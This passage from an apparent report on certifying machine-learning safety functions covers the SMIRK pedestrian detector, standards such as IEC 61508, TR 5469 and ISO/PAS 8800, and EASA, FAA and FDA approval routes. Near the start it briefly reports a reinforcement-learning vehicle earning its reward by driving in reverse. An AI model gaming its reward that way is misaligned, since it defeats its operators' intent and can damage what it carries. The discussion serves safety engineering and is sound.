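The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements in the targeted ones, so Imrie and colleagues would send it back to an earlier stage. This is a good argument for letting testers choose difficult cases. The numbers are less convincing as proof of compliance. With 500 runs, a result of 60.8 percent is consistent with a true rate of 57 percent. The written requirement also limits the time in risky zones on every mission, while the test uses the average, so a vehicle could pass even if it exceeded 20 steps on many missions.

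Looking for problems is especially important with reinforcement learning because a model can earn its reward in a way nobody intended. The paper's example is a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. Testers could not detect this from a rising reward, so they have to watch what the vehicle does.

### What to check again after a change

If SMIRK's developers repair the fault by adding the construction worker to the training images, they have to check the new data, retrain both networks and choose new thresholds. They then have to repeat the tests for all pedestrians, because a network that has learned to accept the construction worker may have become worse at detecting children. They also need a new figure for the final test, since he is now in the training data. The simulator's catalogue gave the team only eight figures, and a few repairs like this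 would use up the rest.

The order of the AMLAS stages suggests how far back a team should go, because each stage relies on the results of those before it:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data | Thresholds, all model tests, system tests |
| New data for the same conditions | Checks on the data, then everything in the row above |
| A wider operational design domain | Hazard analysis and everything after it |
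| A new processor or compiler | Comparison with the trained model, timing, system tests |
| A supplier's new model | Every test the customer can run from outside |

A new random seed alone can change how a model handles unusual images, so the requirements in the top row are justified even when the data are the same. A new processor needs less work if the converted model still matches the trained one. Earlier approval does not carry over automatically. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis whenever the hardware or software that runs the model changes, to decide which evidence the team must renew.

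A new sensor can also require new data. A sharper camera alters every image the model receives, so the old training and test images may no longer represent its input. Saeeda and Abraham note that teams also have to recalibrate the software that combines camera and radar data. A software engineer they interviewed said that as tools and methods evolve, "the risk analysis will give different scores".

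Teams can save work by planning for change from the start. They can automate the tests, hold back some verification images for later versions, and record which results each claim in the safety case depends on. Some regulators will also approve a plan for future changes in advance. Retraining still takes work even with these preparations, so a slightly higher average score is not a good enough reason to do it.

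### Models that belong to somebody else

All these checks are harder when another company owns the model. A developer and test engineer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed could see only a component's inputs and outputs. When it made an error, the team could not tell whether classification, planning or execution had gone wrong. The engineer explained, "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us".

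Unlike a carmaker that installs a supplier's model, a company that uses a language model over the internet has no file that it can freeze. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the provider may update the model without notice, so the version in use may differ from the version in the safety case. Even if the model stays fixed, the provider can change the hardware, the arithmetic or the hidden instructions sent with each request.

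Customers can ask for a contract that guarantees access to one version and notice of changes. They can also send the same test requests every day and compare the answers. But if an update makes the model give a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a daily test of 100 requests has less than a 10 percent chance of catching it on the first day. For a safety function, it is better to run a copy of a model with downloadable weights, or to surround the service with checks that keep the system safe whatever the model answers.

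General-purpose models are also hard to assess. Khlaaf pointed out in 2023 that they have no defined operating conditions and too many uses for anyone to list all the hazards. Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for each application, as carmakers do, and assessing the risks within it. For example, an assessor would evaluate a model's use in ranking bids for a government contract rather than all its possible uses.

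Lee and colleagues offer templates for such cases, based on a review of 112 studies. Each template links a claim to an argument and then to evidence. Some claims concern what a model cannot do, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Others are comparisons, because there may be no agreed right answer to test against. A developer might claim, for example, that the model ranks bids no worse than the officials who previously ranked them.

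Both kinds of claim are weaker than they sound. If a test fails to make a model do something, the testers may just not have found the right prompt, and the model may become more capable when someone connects it to new tools. A comparison is only as reliable as its baseline, and perhaps nobody has ever checked how well the officials ranked bids.

The paper also recommends connecting claims to measurements from the running system, so that the safety case changes when the system does. This addresses the problem of keeping a safety case up to date, which SMIRK avoids by freezing its case. It would also warn an operator when a measured error rate passes its limit, but not when a failure occurs that nobody measures, so the operator still needs people to look for new failures.

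## Choosing among incomplete standards

A standard sets out in advance what evidence is enough. At SIL 3, for example, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated analysis of error-prone code, so a developer knows to run it and an assessor knows to look for the results. SMIRK's developers had nothing similar for their detector. Their target, finding 93 percent of pedestrians, came from the AMLAS guidance, which is not a standard. An assessor might have accepted that figure or insisted on 99 percent, and no agreed rule would have settled the question.

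### Requirements and guidance

Standards bodies publish several kinds of document, and only some contain requirements. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) explains that a normative clause contains a requirement, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must fulfil, while an informative clause contains only guidance. A full International Standard such as IEC 61508 normally has both. A Technical Specification (TS) or a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) can also contain requirements, but committees use these forms when a subject is still developing or the need is urgent. A Technical Report (TR) is purely informative, so it has no requirements to comply with.

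The distinction matters less in court because, as Ladkin notes, courts take both kinds of text as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done. After an accident, a company that had ignored published guidance on ML might have to explain why, even though the guidance was never mandatory.

These were the main documents for ML in safety functions in early December 2026:

| Document | Status | Force | Subject | Main gap |
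|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | In force | Requirements | Electronic safety systems in any industry | No way to assess a learned model |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed 13 November 2026, not yet published | Requirements | The same | Relies on TS 22440 for learned models |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | Guidance | ML in and around safety functions | Nothing to comply with |
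| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in three parts | Requirements, guidance and examples | The same | Unfinished |
| ISO 26262 | Published | Requirements | Faults in vehicle electronics | Networks that miss people without any fault |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Requirements | Vehicle functions that work as built but not well enough | Treats ML in an annex |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Requirements and recommendations | AI in road vehicles | Assumes that target error rates already exist |
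| UL 4600 | Published 2020, revised since | Requirements for the safety case | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | No numerical limit on risk |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Recommended practice | ML in aircraft and air traffic control | Excludes the most critical functions |
| China-led car standard | Begun September 2026 | None yet | AI in automated cars | Still to be written |

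General AI standards exist too. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists a five-part series on data quality among many others, and European committees are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A data-quality standard can help a team manage its images, but it doesn't set a limit on how many pedestrians the system may miss.

### The three technology classes

The most detailed guidance for all industries is TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it word for word as an Indian standard. Engineers who follow it first decide what role the ML component plays. The roles have six usage levels, shown here with invented examples from a car like SMIRK's:

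| Usage level | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can act automatically | A detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot act automatically | A network that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can act automatically | A tool that writes braking code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot act automatically | A tool that writes code for a warning light |
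| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network that slows the car near schools, so that it needs emergency braking less often |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A voice assistant on its own computer |

The engineers then put the technology in one of three classes, according to whether known methods can show that it has the properties the application needs:

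- Class I: existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods close the gap.

One component can contain elements from different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be class I, because programmers wrote them and reviewers can read them. TR 5469 describes the deep learning model itself as more likely to be class II or III. It restricts every level except D to models that stop learning before they enter service.

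For class I, engineers apply the existing standards. For class III, TR 5469 offers nothing except at level D, where separation protects the safety function. Most useful ML would have to go in class II. For that class, the table of classes calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" at all five levels from A1 to C. Engineers have to assemble this set from existing standards and from chapters on testing, monitoring and redundancy, so two competent teams could end up with very different requirements.

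Ladkin raises a more basic objection, that TR 5469 does not cover adaptive control. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, and treats the algorithm much like an ordinary software library. Ladkin compares this with the NF-15B, a NASA research aircraft whose neural network helped compute control commands so that a pilot could keep flying after damage. In such an aircraft, the adaptive controller contains the AI and also embodies the goals of the application, and a wrong command can cause harm directly.

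TR 5469 never defines "algorithm", so Ladkin's reading is as legitimate as any. The objection is weaker if the word means the code that performs the network's arithmetic, which does resemble a library. SMIRK fits the description under either reading, since its network only returns an answer and hand-written code applies the brakes. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands fits much less well.

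### How the third edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI. The third edition will permit some of it. BSI, the British standards body, gives the scope of the 2025 draft of Part 1 on its page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It doesn't mention class III software, which therefore has no route to a SIL.

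A note in the draft allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. This is reasonable, because a processor can fail at random whatever software it runs. But a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for running a class III pedestrian detector, and a hurried buyer might assume the rating also covers the detector.

The draft of Part 3, on software, makes the rule less clear. Its scope statement is missing some words as BSI prints it, so a reader could take it to cover all three classes without conditions. Developers should check the published wording. IEC (2026) lists a clarification on "software technology class" among the main changes in the final draft of Part 1, so the classes remain. The ten main changes that IEC lists for Part 3 include no requirements specific to ML, but one is a set of requirements for repeating old tests after a change,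 which would be useful whenever a team retrains a model. *Standards Development*, a page by an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The third edition will also refer class II developers to TS 22440, which may not be ready when the edition comes out. As DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains, Part 1 will contain the requirements. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 ended in April 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* records. In June, the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore (2026), which has a voting member in the group, was still presenting the series from a draft.

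### Classifying the pedestrian detector

SMIRK's detector belongs at level A1 because it decides whether the car brakes, without waiting for the driver. Its developers might prefer level C, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible and SMIRK only adds protection. TR 5469 allows level C for a technique that clearly reduces risk and whose failure isn't critical. That description fits a missed pedestrian, but not ghost braking, a danger the car wouldn't have without SMIRK. The second network also belongs at A1, since SMIRK won't brake for an object that this network rejects.

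The class is harder to determine. The trained model can't be class I, because reviewers have no specification to compare it with. Whether it is class II or III depends on how much risk reduction it has to provide. The failure rates in IEC 61508 are a rough guide.

A car seldom needs emergency braking for a pedestrian more than once a year. At SIL 1, a function that acts this rarely may fail on up to one demand in ten. SMIRK hit the pedestrian in at least two of its 50 simulated drives. If those drives were a random sample of real ones, two failures would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 12 percent, slightly above the 10 percent allowed. With more tests and better performance at close range, the developers could plausibly reach SIL 1 for missed pedestrians, so a class II claim is at least arguable.

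Ghost braking is different because SMIRK can brake wrongly at any time. Suppose that once an hour the radar indicates that the car is on course to hit an object other than a pedestrian, and the detector examines ten images each time. With false detections in 0.015 percent of images, the car would brake needlessly about once every 670 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires more than 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. If the false detections cluster in the same few encounters, the car will make fewer needless stops, but even a tenfold reduction would leave far too many. Unless the developers add something that catches these errors, the detector is class III for this hazard.

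TR 5469 has no numerical boundary between the two classes, and the developer who classifies a component has an interest in choosing class II. An assessor should ask for a calculation like this, with real figures for how often the radar raises an alarm.

### The car standards and the missing number

A carmaker would normally use the vehicle standards instead. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, explains that engineers use ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI, together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. If SMIRK's detector misses a pedestrian even though nothing is broken, both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply.

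Experts from 17 countries wrote ISO/PAS 8800, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. A team that follows it begins with an assurance argument and a set of AI safety requirements before turning to data management and model development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for those requirements, including the safety requirements for the whole AI system, a definition of the inputs it can receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. For SMIRK, a careful definition of the inputs would have listed work clothing, and the team might have noticed before the final test that nobody in the training images wore any.

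ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't provide target error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes somebody has already derived them from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. The older standards are supposed to supply this breakdown, but according to the paper they don't do so for cars that drive themselves and hand back control on request. Salay and colleagues and Pai showed how to derive such rates, but both derivations relied heavily on assumptions about independence. A team can therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 faithfully and still have to justify its most important figure, the target error rate, without support from the standards.

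UL 4600, an American standard, doesn't supply the figure either, so developers set their own limit on risk. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, which makes developers less likely to forget one. It is for vehicles without a supervising driver, which excludes SMIRK.

In September 2026, China's standards administration approved work on an international standard for AI in automated cars, under joint Chinese and American leadership, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. The project aims to set a numerical limit, and Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives the central figure as at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems for different driving scenarios.

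How strict the limit is depends on what counts as an incident, which the article does not define. Over Waymo's roughly 11 million driverless hours, the limit would allow about 1,085 incidents. If an incident is a crash with a reported injury, the limit is far too loose, because that is slightly more than human drivers would be expected to have and about six times Waymo's count. The limit is strict if an incident is any situation in which a person has to take over. Zhao and colleagues estimate that Waymo's earlier test cars went about 300 hours between takeovers.

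Dividing the number among subsystems will be just as difficult. If ten subsystems share the allowance equally, each may fail once in 100,000 hours, which is just outside SIL 1. But this calculation holds only if every subsystem failure causes an incident and no incident comes from the interaction of two subsystems that are each working acceptably. Still, publishing a clearly defined number would help, because developers and assessors currently have none to dispute.

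### Choices open to the developer

SMIRK's developers could leave the detector where it is, follow ISO/PAS 8800 and derive the target rates themselves. The maker of a factory robot has no equivalent until TS 22440 appears, but could use ISO/PAS 8800 even though it was written for cars. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of its technical content is useful in other industries. That is probably true of the content on data and requirements, which raise the same questions in a factory, but an assessor working to IEC 61508 has no obligation to accept work based on it.

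Another option is to assign the safety requirement to a conventional monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for ISO 26262 and calls it a clear path to certification even for the most critical functions. That is too optimistic for a pedestrian detector, because a monitor counts toward the requirement only for the failures it detects. To detect a missed pedestrian, it must be able to find the pedestrian independently.

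The developers could also limit how hard the detector can make the car brake. If SMIRK braked at half force, the car would need about 48 metres to stop from 70 km/h instead of 24. It could still stop in time if it began to brake within 1.5 seconds of the radar's warning, compared with 2.8 seconds at full force. A false alarm would be much less likely to cause a rear-end crash, so the developers could justify a lower integrity level for that hazard. Weaker braking would harm some pedestrians whom SMIRK detects late, and the team would need to estimate how many. This looks like the best place to start for SMIRK, because ghost braking is what puts the detector in class III.

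Finally, they could take the network out of the safety function. The radar alone would trigger braking, and the network, running on a separate computer, would only draw boxes on the driver's screen. This would satisfy level D and make the paperwork easy, but the car would brake for every cone in its path.

### The first aviation standard

The aviation standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, will start with the less critical functions. Aircraft makers grade functions from DAL A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to DAL E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue will cover only C and D, the two lowest levels that carry assurance requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the American and European bodies writing the standard, adds that the models must learn from labelled examples and must not adapt in service. Developers can't use the first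 issue for a function that the hazard analysis puts above level C.

The cut-off roughly matches what testing can show. For large aircraft, regulators usually expect a failure with "major" effects, the kind associated with level C, to occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. Testing for 300,000 hours without a failure would support a claim to meet that limit, but level B would take about 100 times as long and level A about 10,000 times. The committee justifies the cut-off more generally, as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

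The presentation is less careful when it describes safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds". SMIRK passed its threshold for missed pedestrians even though it missed the construction worker too often. Thresholds work only if the hazard analysis identifies every group and condition that matters and engineers set thresholds for each.

The document is also late. SAE and EUROCAE formed their joint committee in 2019. The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027. Until then, even a team with a suitable level C function will have the objectives but few official examples of how to meet them.

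### Whether to write the rules now

Some delay is defensible because nobody has much evidence yet about which methods make ML components safer. In 2018, a committee seeking a neural-network version of the coverage measure for aircraft software might well have required neuron coverage. Two years later, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that trying to increase it made tests worse. Removing the requirement would have taken more drafts and ballots, and IEC 61508 has now gone 16 years without a new edition. Meanwhile, companies would have kept producing coverage figures, and assessors would have had to accept them.

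People close to TS 22440 have similar doubts. In its announcement of a talk on the series, Exida says the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones have yet to be discovered.

Committees have also argued about the order of publication. In *Current Affairs in Standardisation*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew recalls that Britain asked for a one-year delay to the road-vehicle work so that TR 5469 could come out first. Britain feared that the car experts would develop a separate approach, but its request failed. TR 5469 still came out first, 11 months before ISO/PAS 8800.

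The drawback of having no rules depends on the industry. Carmakers already sell learned detectors, and Waymo built its record without a finished standard for its networks, so waiting for one leaves each company to decide for itself what is safe enough. In a factory that follows the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, waiting keeps ML out of safety functions. A camera that uses ML to recognise a hand near a press can't count as a safety function, even if it would prevent injuries.

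In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects the burden of proof to shift. Kindermann writes that after an accident today "people would ask why I took that risk and used AI", but that one day they may ask why an engineer did not use it. In the meantime, Kindermann would ask AI developers for requirements management, version control and solid proof that the concept works, including for functions below SIL 1.

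A committee should begin with requirements that don't depend on unsettled research. It can require developers to keep final test data away from the people who train the model, to record which version produced which result, and to repeat the tests after retraining. These rules are unlikely to look mistaken in five years, whereas required coverage measures or a fixed list of approved monitors might.

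The third edition of IEC 61508 makes it possible to put only the classes in the basic standard, which changes slowly, and the methods for class II in TS 22440, which a committee can replace without revising everything else. This arrangement is sensible, but it gives developers no methods to apply until TS 22440 exists.

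## Getting approval while the rules are unsettled

A company that can't wait for TS 22440 or ED-324 can still ask a regulator for approval. Aviation is the clearest example, because an authority must approve an aircraft and its safety equipment before anyone may use them. Aviation rules mostly state what a system must achieve. The applicant proposes a means of compliance, which is a method of showing that the system achieves it, and the authority accepts or rejects the proposal. Both sides normally rely on a published standard for conventional software, but they have to work out the method together for an ML component.

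A developer who can demonstrate safety in a new way may be able to get approval under existing US aviation rules. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report on an industry panel, quotes Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, describing the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator" as a "skeleton key" in the regulations. The Administrator is the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the difficulty is finding out what the Administrator will accept.

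### The 2021 statement of concerns

In April 2021 SAE International and EUROCAE published a joint statement of concerns before starting to draft their ML standard. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems and assesses whether they suit ML. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, it found that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, endorsed the concerns.

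Most of them are the problems SMIRK's developers met: data in place of written requirements, gaps in the training data, and behaviour that is hard to predict or explain. Another concerns the rest of the aircraft. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the runway to within 10 metres 99 percent of the time. The software that uses the estimate may be designed for an instrument whose error never exceeds a fixed limit. If that limit is 10 metres and the network makes ten estimates a second, the error will exceed the limit about once every ten seconds, and somebody has to decide what the software should do then.

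The statement gave regulators a shared list of problems but no accepted way to solve them. EASA and the FAA then looked for one, but took the steps in opposite order.

### EASA writes general guidance first

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020, and concept papers in 2021 and 2024 that set out what it expects of applicants. The agency sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can select and perform actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system decides and acts by itself, with remote monitoring at most.

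The central idea is learning assurance. Since nobody can trace a network's behaviour to written requirements, the developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model copes with new and disturbed inputs. These are the main objectives in the 2024 paper by EASA:

| Stage | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Data | Define the operating conditions and the data quality needed, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing |
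| Training | Record the software, settings and starting parameters, and show that training is reproducible and stable |
| Trained model | State numerical limits on how much worse it will do on new data, verify them, and test its response to small disturbances and adverse conditions |
| Installed model | Show that conversion for the aircraft's computer did no harm, and repeat the performance tests |
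| Service | Monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within limits, and record data for investigators |

The table is a good checklist, but some of the objectives are much harder to meet than others. A team can keep its test data separate with discipline, but it is less clear what would count as reproducible training. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained their classifiers, the resulting versions agreed on one test and differed widely on another, so the same training process could pass or fail depending on the test. EASA warns that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of its objectives.

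A developer that can't fully meet the objectives on learning assurance or explainability can add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that shuts off the ML component and hands over to a conventional backup. This mitigation can't make up for an inadequate hazard analysis, so the developer can't claim credit for a backup against hazards it didn't look for.

A concept paper isn't law, but EASA made the first one binding on applicants through a special condition, an additional requirement for a design feature that the ordinary rules don't adequately cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) explains that applicants had proposed neural networks in recent certification projects, and that the existing rules for small aeroplanes lacked provisions on explainability and ethics. The condition is very short and requires the applicant to demonstrate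 compliance with each applicable objective in the concept paper and plan development accordingly. A developer therefore knows what to address, but still has to agree with EASA on how much evidence is enough for each objective.

### The two levels EASA will not yet accept

Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept only applications with no ML parts at levels A or B, which cover the most critical functions. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. EASA's reasons are that operators have little experience with the guidance and that nobody has yet settled how to meet some of the hardest objectives for the highest levels.

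EASA also doesn't let applicants avoid the limit by assigning lower development levels to items inside an ML component. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes build a critical function from independent parts and develop each part to a lower level than the whole. An applicant can't use this method to justify level C treatment for a network in a level B function on the grounds that a second channel checks it.

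This restriction rules out some of the most valuable potential uses of ML. A camera system that guided an airliner to the runway in fog could cause a crash if it failed, so its function would probably be assigned level A or B. But the restriction seems reasonable, because even a level C claim for a camera network is hard to support with the available methods.

### From guidance to rules

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first binding rules on AI. The rules set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA says the rules should maintain the current level of safety and lay a foundation for using AI in more areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular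 fields. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would come in 2026.

US manufacturers are wary of this kind of rulebook. Their trade association, AIA, argues that an ML system should face no higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. This principle is right, because passengers don't care which method produced a failure. But showing that an ML system meets the same requirements can take different evidence, because reviewers can't check a neural network by reading it.

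AIA also says that bias and discrimination are outside an aviation safety regulator's remit. But EASA's objective covers bias only as far as it could harm performance and safety. The objection is stronger against other items on EASA's list, such as an analysis of the system's environmental impact over its whole life. Developers have to spend time on these items, which don't help show that a network gives the right answer.

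A third concept paper followed in June 2026, as a draft open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person responsible may be elsewhere during the operation or not involved in it at all (EASA, 2026).

The draft may also loosen one restriction. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post summarising the paper, describes a proposal called net safety benefit, under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to failures with catastrophic effects, and an EASA board would decide each case.

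There is a good argument for requiring less evidence for beneficial systems. Certification is traditionally based on what happens when a system fails and gives no credit for accidents it prevents, so strict requirements can keep a useful warning system off aircraft that would otherwise have none. But the reasoning is circular, because developers would be excused from supplying some of the evidence needed to show that their system is beneficial.

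One way around the problem, which the post also mentions, is to run the system in "shadow operations", where it processes data from real flights without affecting them. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, one year without a dangerous error would support a claim that such errors occur at most once per million hours. That would be useful evidence for a level C function, provided someone could determine afterwards what the correct outputs were.

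### The FAA and the cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA started working on machine learning around 2022 and prefers to learn from concrete projects. Applicants use the existing process unless it is clearly inadequate. When a project raises a question that the rules don't answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, a document that records the problem and the agreed way to show compliance.

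The best-documented example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how it went.

Collins first chose a function that could do little harm. The adviser only makes a suggestion, which the pilot can ignore, so it has level D. A bad suggestion would typically waste fuel. Evans reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the purpose was to test the certification path. Because the risk was low, both sides could concentrate on what evidence an ML component needs.

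Collins then submitted a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, and which training tools and settings it used. It included test results showing that the trained model met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

According to Ford, Collins and the FAA worked on the project for more than a year. They agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment, so Collins can use it in more than one product. Although the network is only a small part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax the requirements for it.

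Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new ML algorithms. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because the FAA approved a way to show compliance, and approving a finished product is a further step.

The choice of function also avoided the hardest problem, which is checking a network when there is no reference to compare it with. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. Collins can run that algorithm on any number of flights and compare the answers, much as engineers could compare the collision-avoidance networks with the table they replaced. The agreement is therefore a useful precedent for networks that imitate a known calculation. It is a much weaker precedent for networks that interpret camera images, such as pedestrian detectors, because they have no such reference.

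### Which order works better

EASA gives every applicant the same list of objectives before the applicant spends money on development, and lets companies without a project comment on the list. The weakness is that EASA had to write many of the objectives before anyone had tried to meet them. The FAA tests each requirement on a real product. But the first applicant has to educate the regulator at its own expense, applicants choose easy cases, and the next company may not know what the last one agreed. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both agencies to publish more detailed positions on common uses, which would fix that last problem.

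In practice the two approaches have moved closer together. EASA also negotiates case by case, using special conditions, and the FAA also hopes to adopt an industry standard eventually. Both begin with less critical functions. The FAA wants several figures for the finished model, including the confidence in its outputs and how fully the data cover the valid inputs.

A manufacturer that wants to sell in both the US and Europe still has to satisfy both the FAA and EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make some ML products uneconomic, and advise developers to prepare for the stricter of the two requirements on each point. They also want the agencies to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and to run joint pilot projects. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agencies announced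 regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. These reviews may help, but applicants need a common means of compliance.

### What authorities have approved since

Companies have been quicker to predict approvals than to document them. Warwick reports in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the Swiss start-up Daedalean expected PilotEye, a cockpit system that detects objects with a neural network, to be certified by early 2025. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of that year.

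In September 2026 EASA summarised its work for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. The summary lists concept papers, the rule proposal and research projects among its recent results, but no approved product, and it describes assistance to aircrew as an application that the industry is exploring (EASA, 2026). EASA had good reason to mention a certified cockpit network to that audience if one existed, so a developer planning a project shouldn't count on finding a European precedent to copy.

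New applicants are still choosing advisory roles. The same month, EASA selected ten AI systems from 50 entries for a competition at its conference in Cologne. One finalist, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information and compare options in emergencies and other difficult decisions. The company stresses that the pilot decides. Leaving the decision to the pilot makes approval easier, but safety then depends more on the pilot noticing bad advice, and the developer has to demonstrate that pilots can do this.

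### Approving changes in advance

Approval of a frozen model such as Collins's covers only that version. Another speaker on Ford's panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation, hoped that developers would be able to update trained models periodically without full recertification. He said that regulators and industry still had to define the mechanism for this.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes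 without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and wants to retrain it on images from new scanners as hospitals buy them. Its plan might require 2,000 new images from each scanner model, a test set the developers have never used, and detection of at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs on every scanner, old or new. If a retrained version detects only 91 percent on one scanner, the company cannot release it under the plan. Adding tumour detection would require a new application, because it changes what the device is for.

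The plan speeds up updates and removes an incentive to keep an outdated model in use because replacing it means more paperwork. The risk is that the regulator judges a test procedure without seeing its results. A badly written plan could also let performance drift. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates can lower performance by five points without breaking any rule. The plan should require comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed, and replacing the test images before the developers learn too much from them.

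An aviation version would be most practical for functions such as the altitude adviser, where the conventional algorithm can supply unlimited test answers. For a camera system, the developer would need a new set of labelled test images every few updates.

### Cars, with and without prior approval

A carmaker in the United States certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and can then sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later test vehicles, investigate defects and require a recall. In the EU, a national authority has to approve each vehicle type before sale, based on tests and documents, and other member countries accept that approval.

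Self-certification gets new technology on the road faster, but some of the evidence about its safety then comes from its use among the public. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis drove past stopped school buses. Such a recall is quick because the company can update every car remotely, but it comes only after the dangerous behaviour has occurred.

Either system could miss a fault like SMIRK's. Standards for automatic emergency braking prescribe a few track tests in which a dummy crosses the road at set speeds. SMIRK too often fails to detect the construction worker, but it could still pass these tests if no dummy wore work clothes.

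New UN rules on automated driving go beyond fixed tests. They come in two versions, one for countries with type approval and one for countries with self-certification. Both require the manufacturer to have a safety case for the driving system, an organised process for managing safety, and a way to monitor and report what happens in service. Under type approval, an authority audits this material before sale, while under self-certification the manufacturer must be able to produce it.

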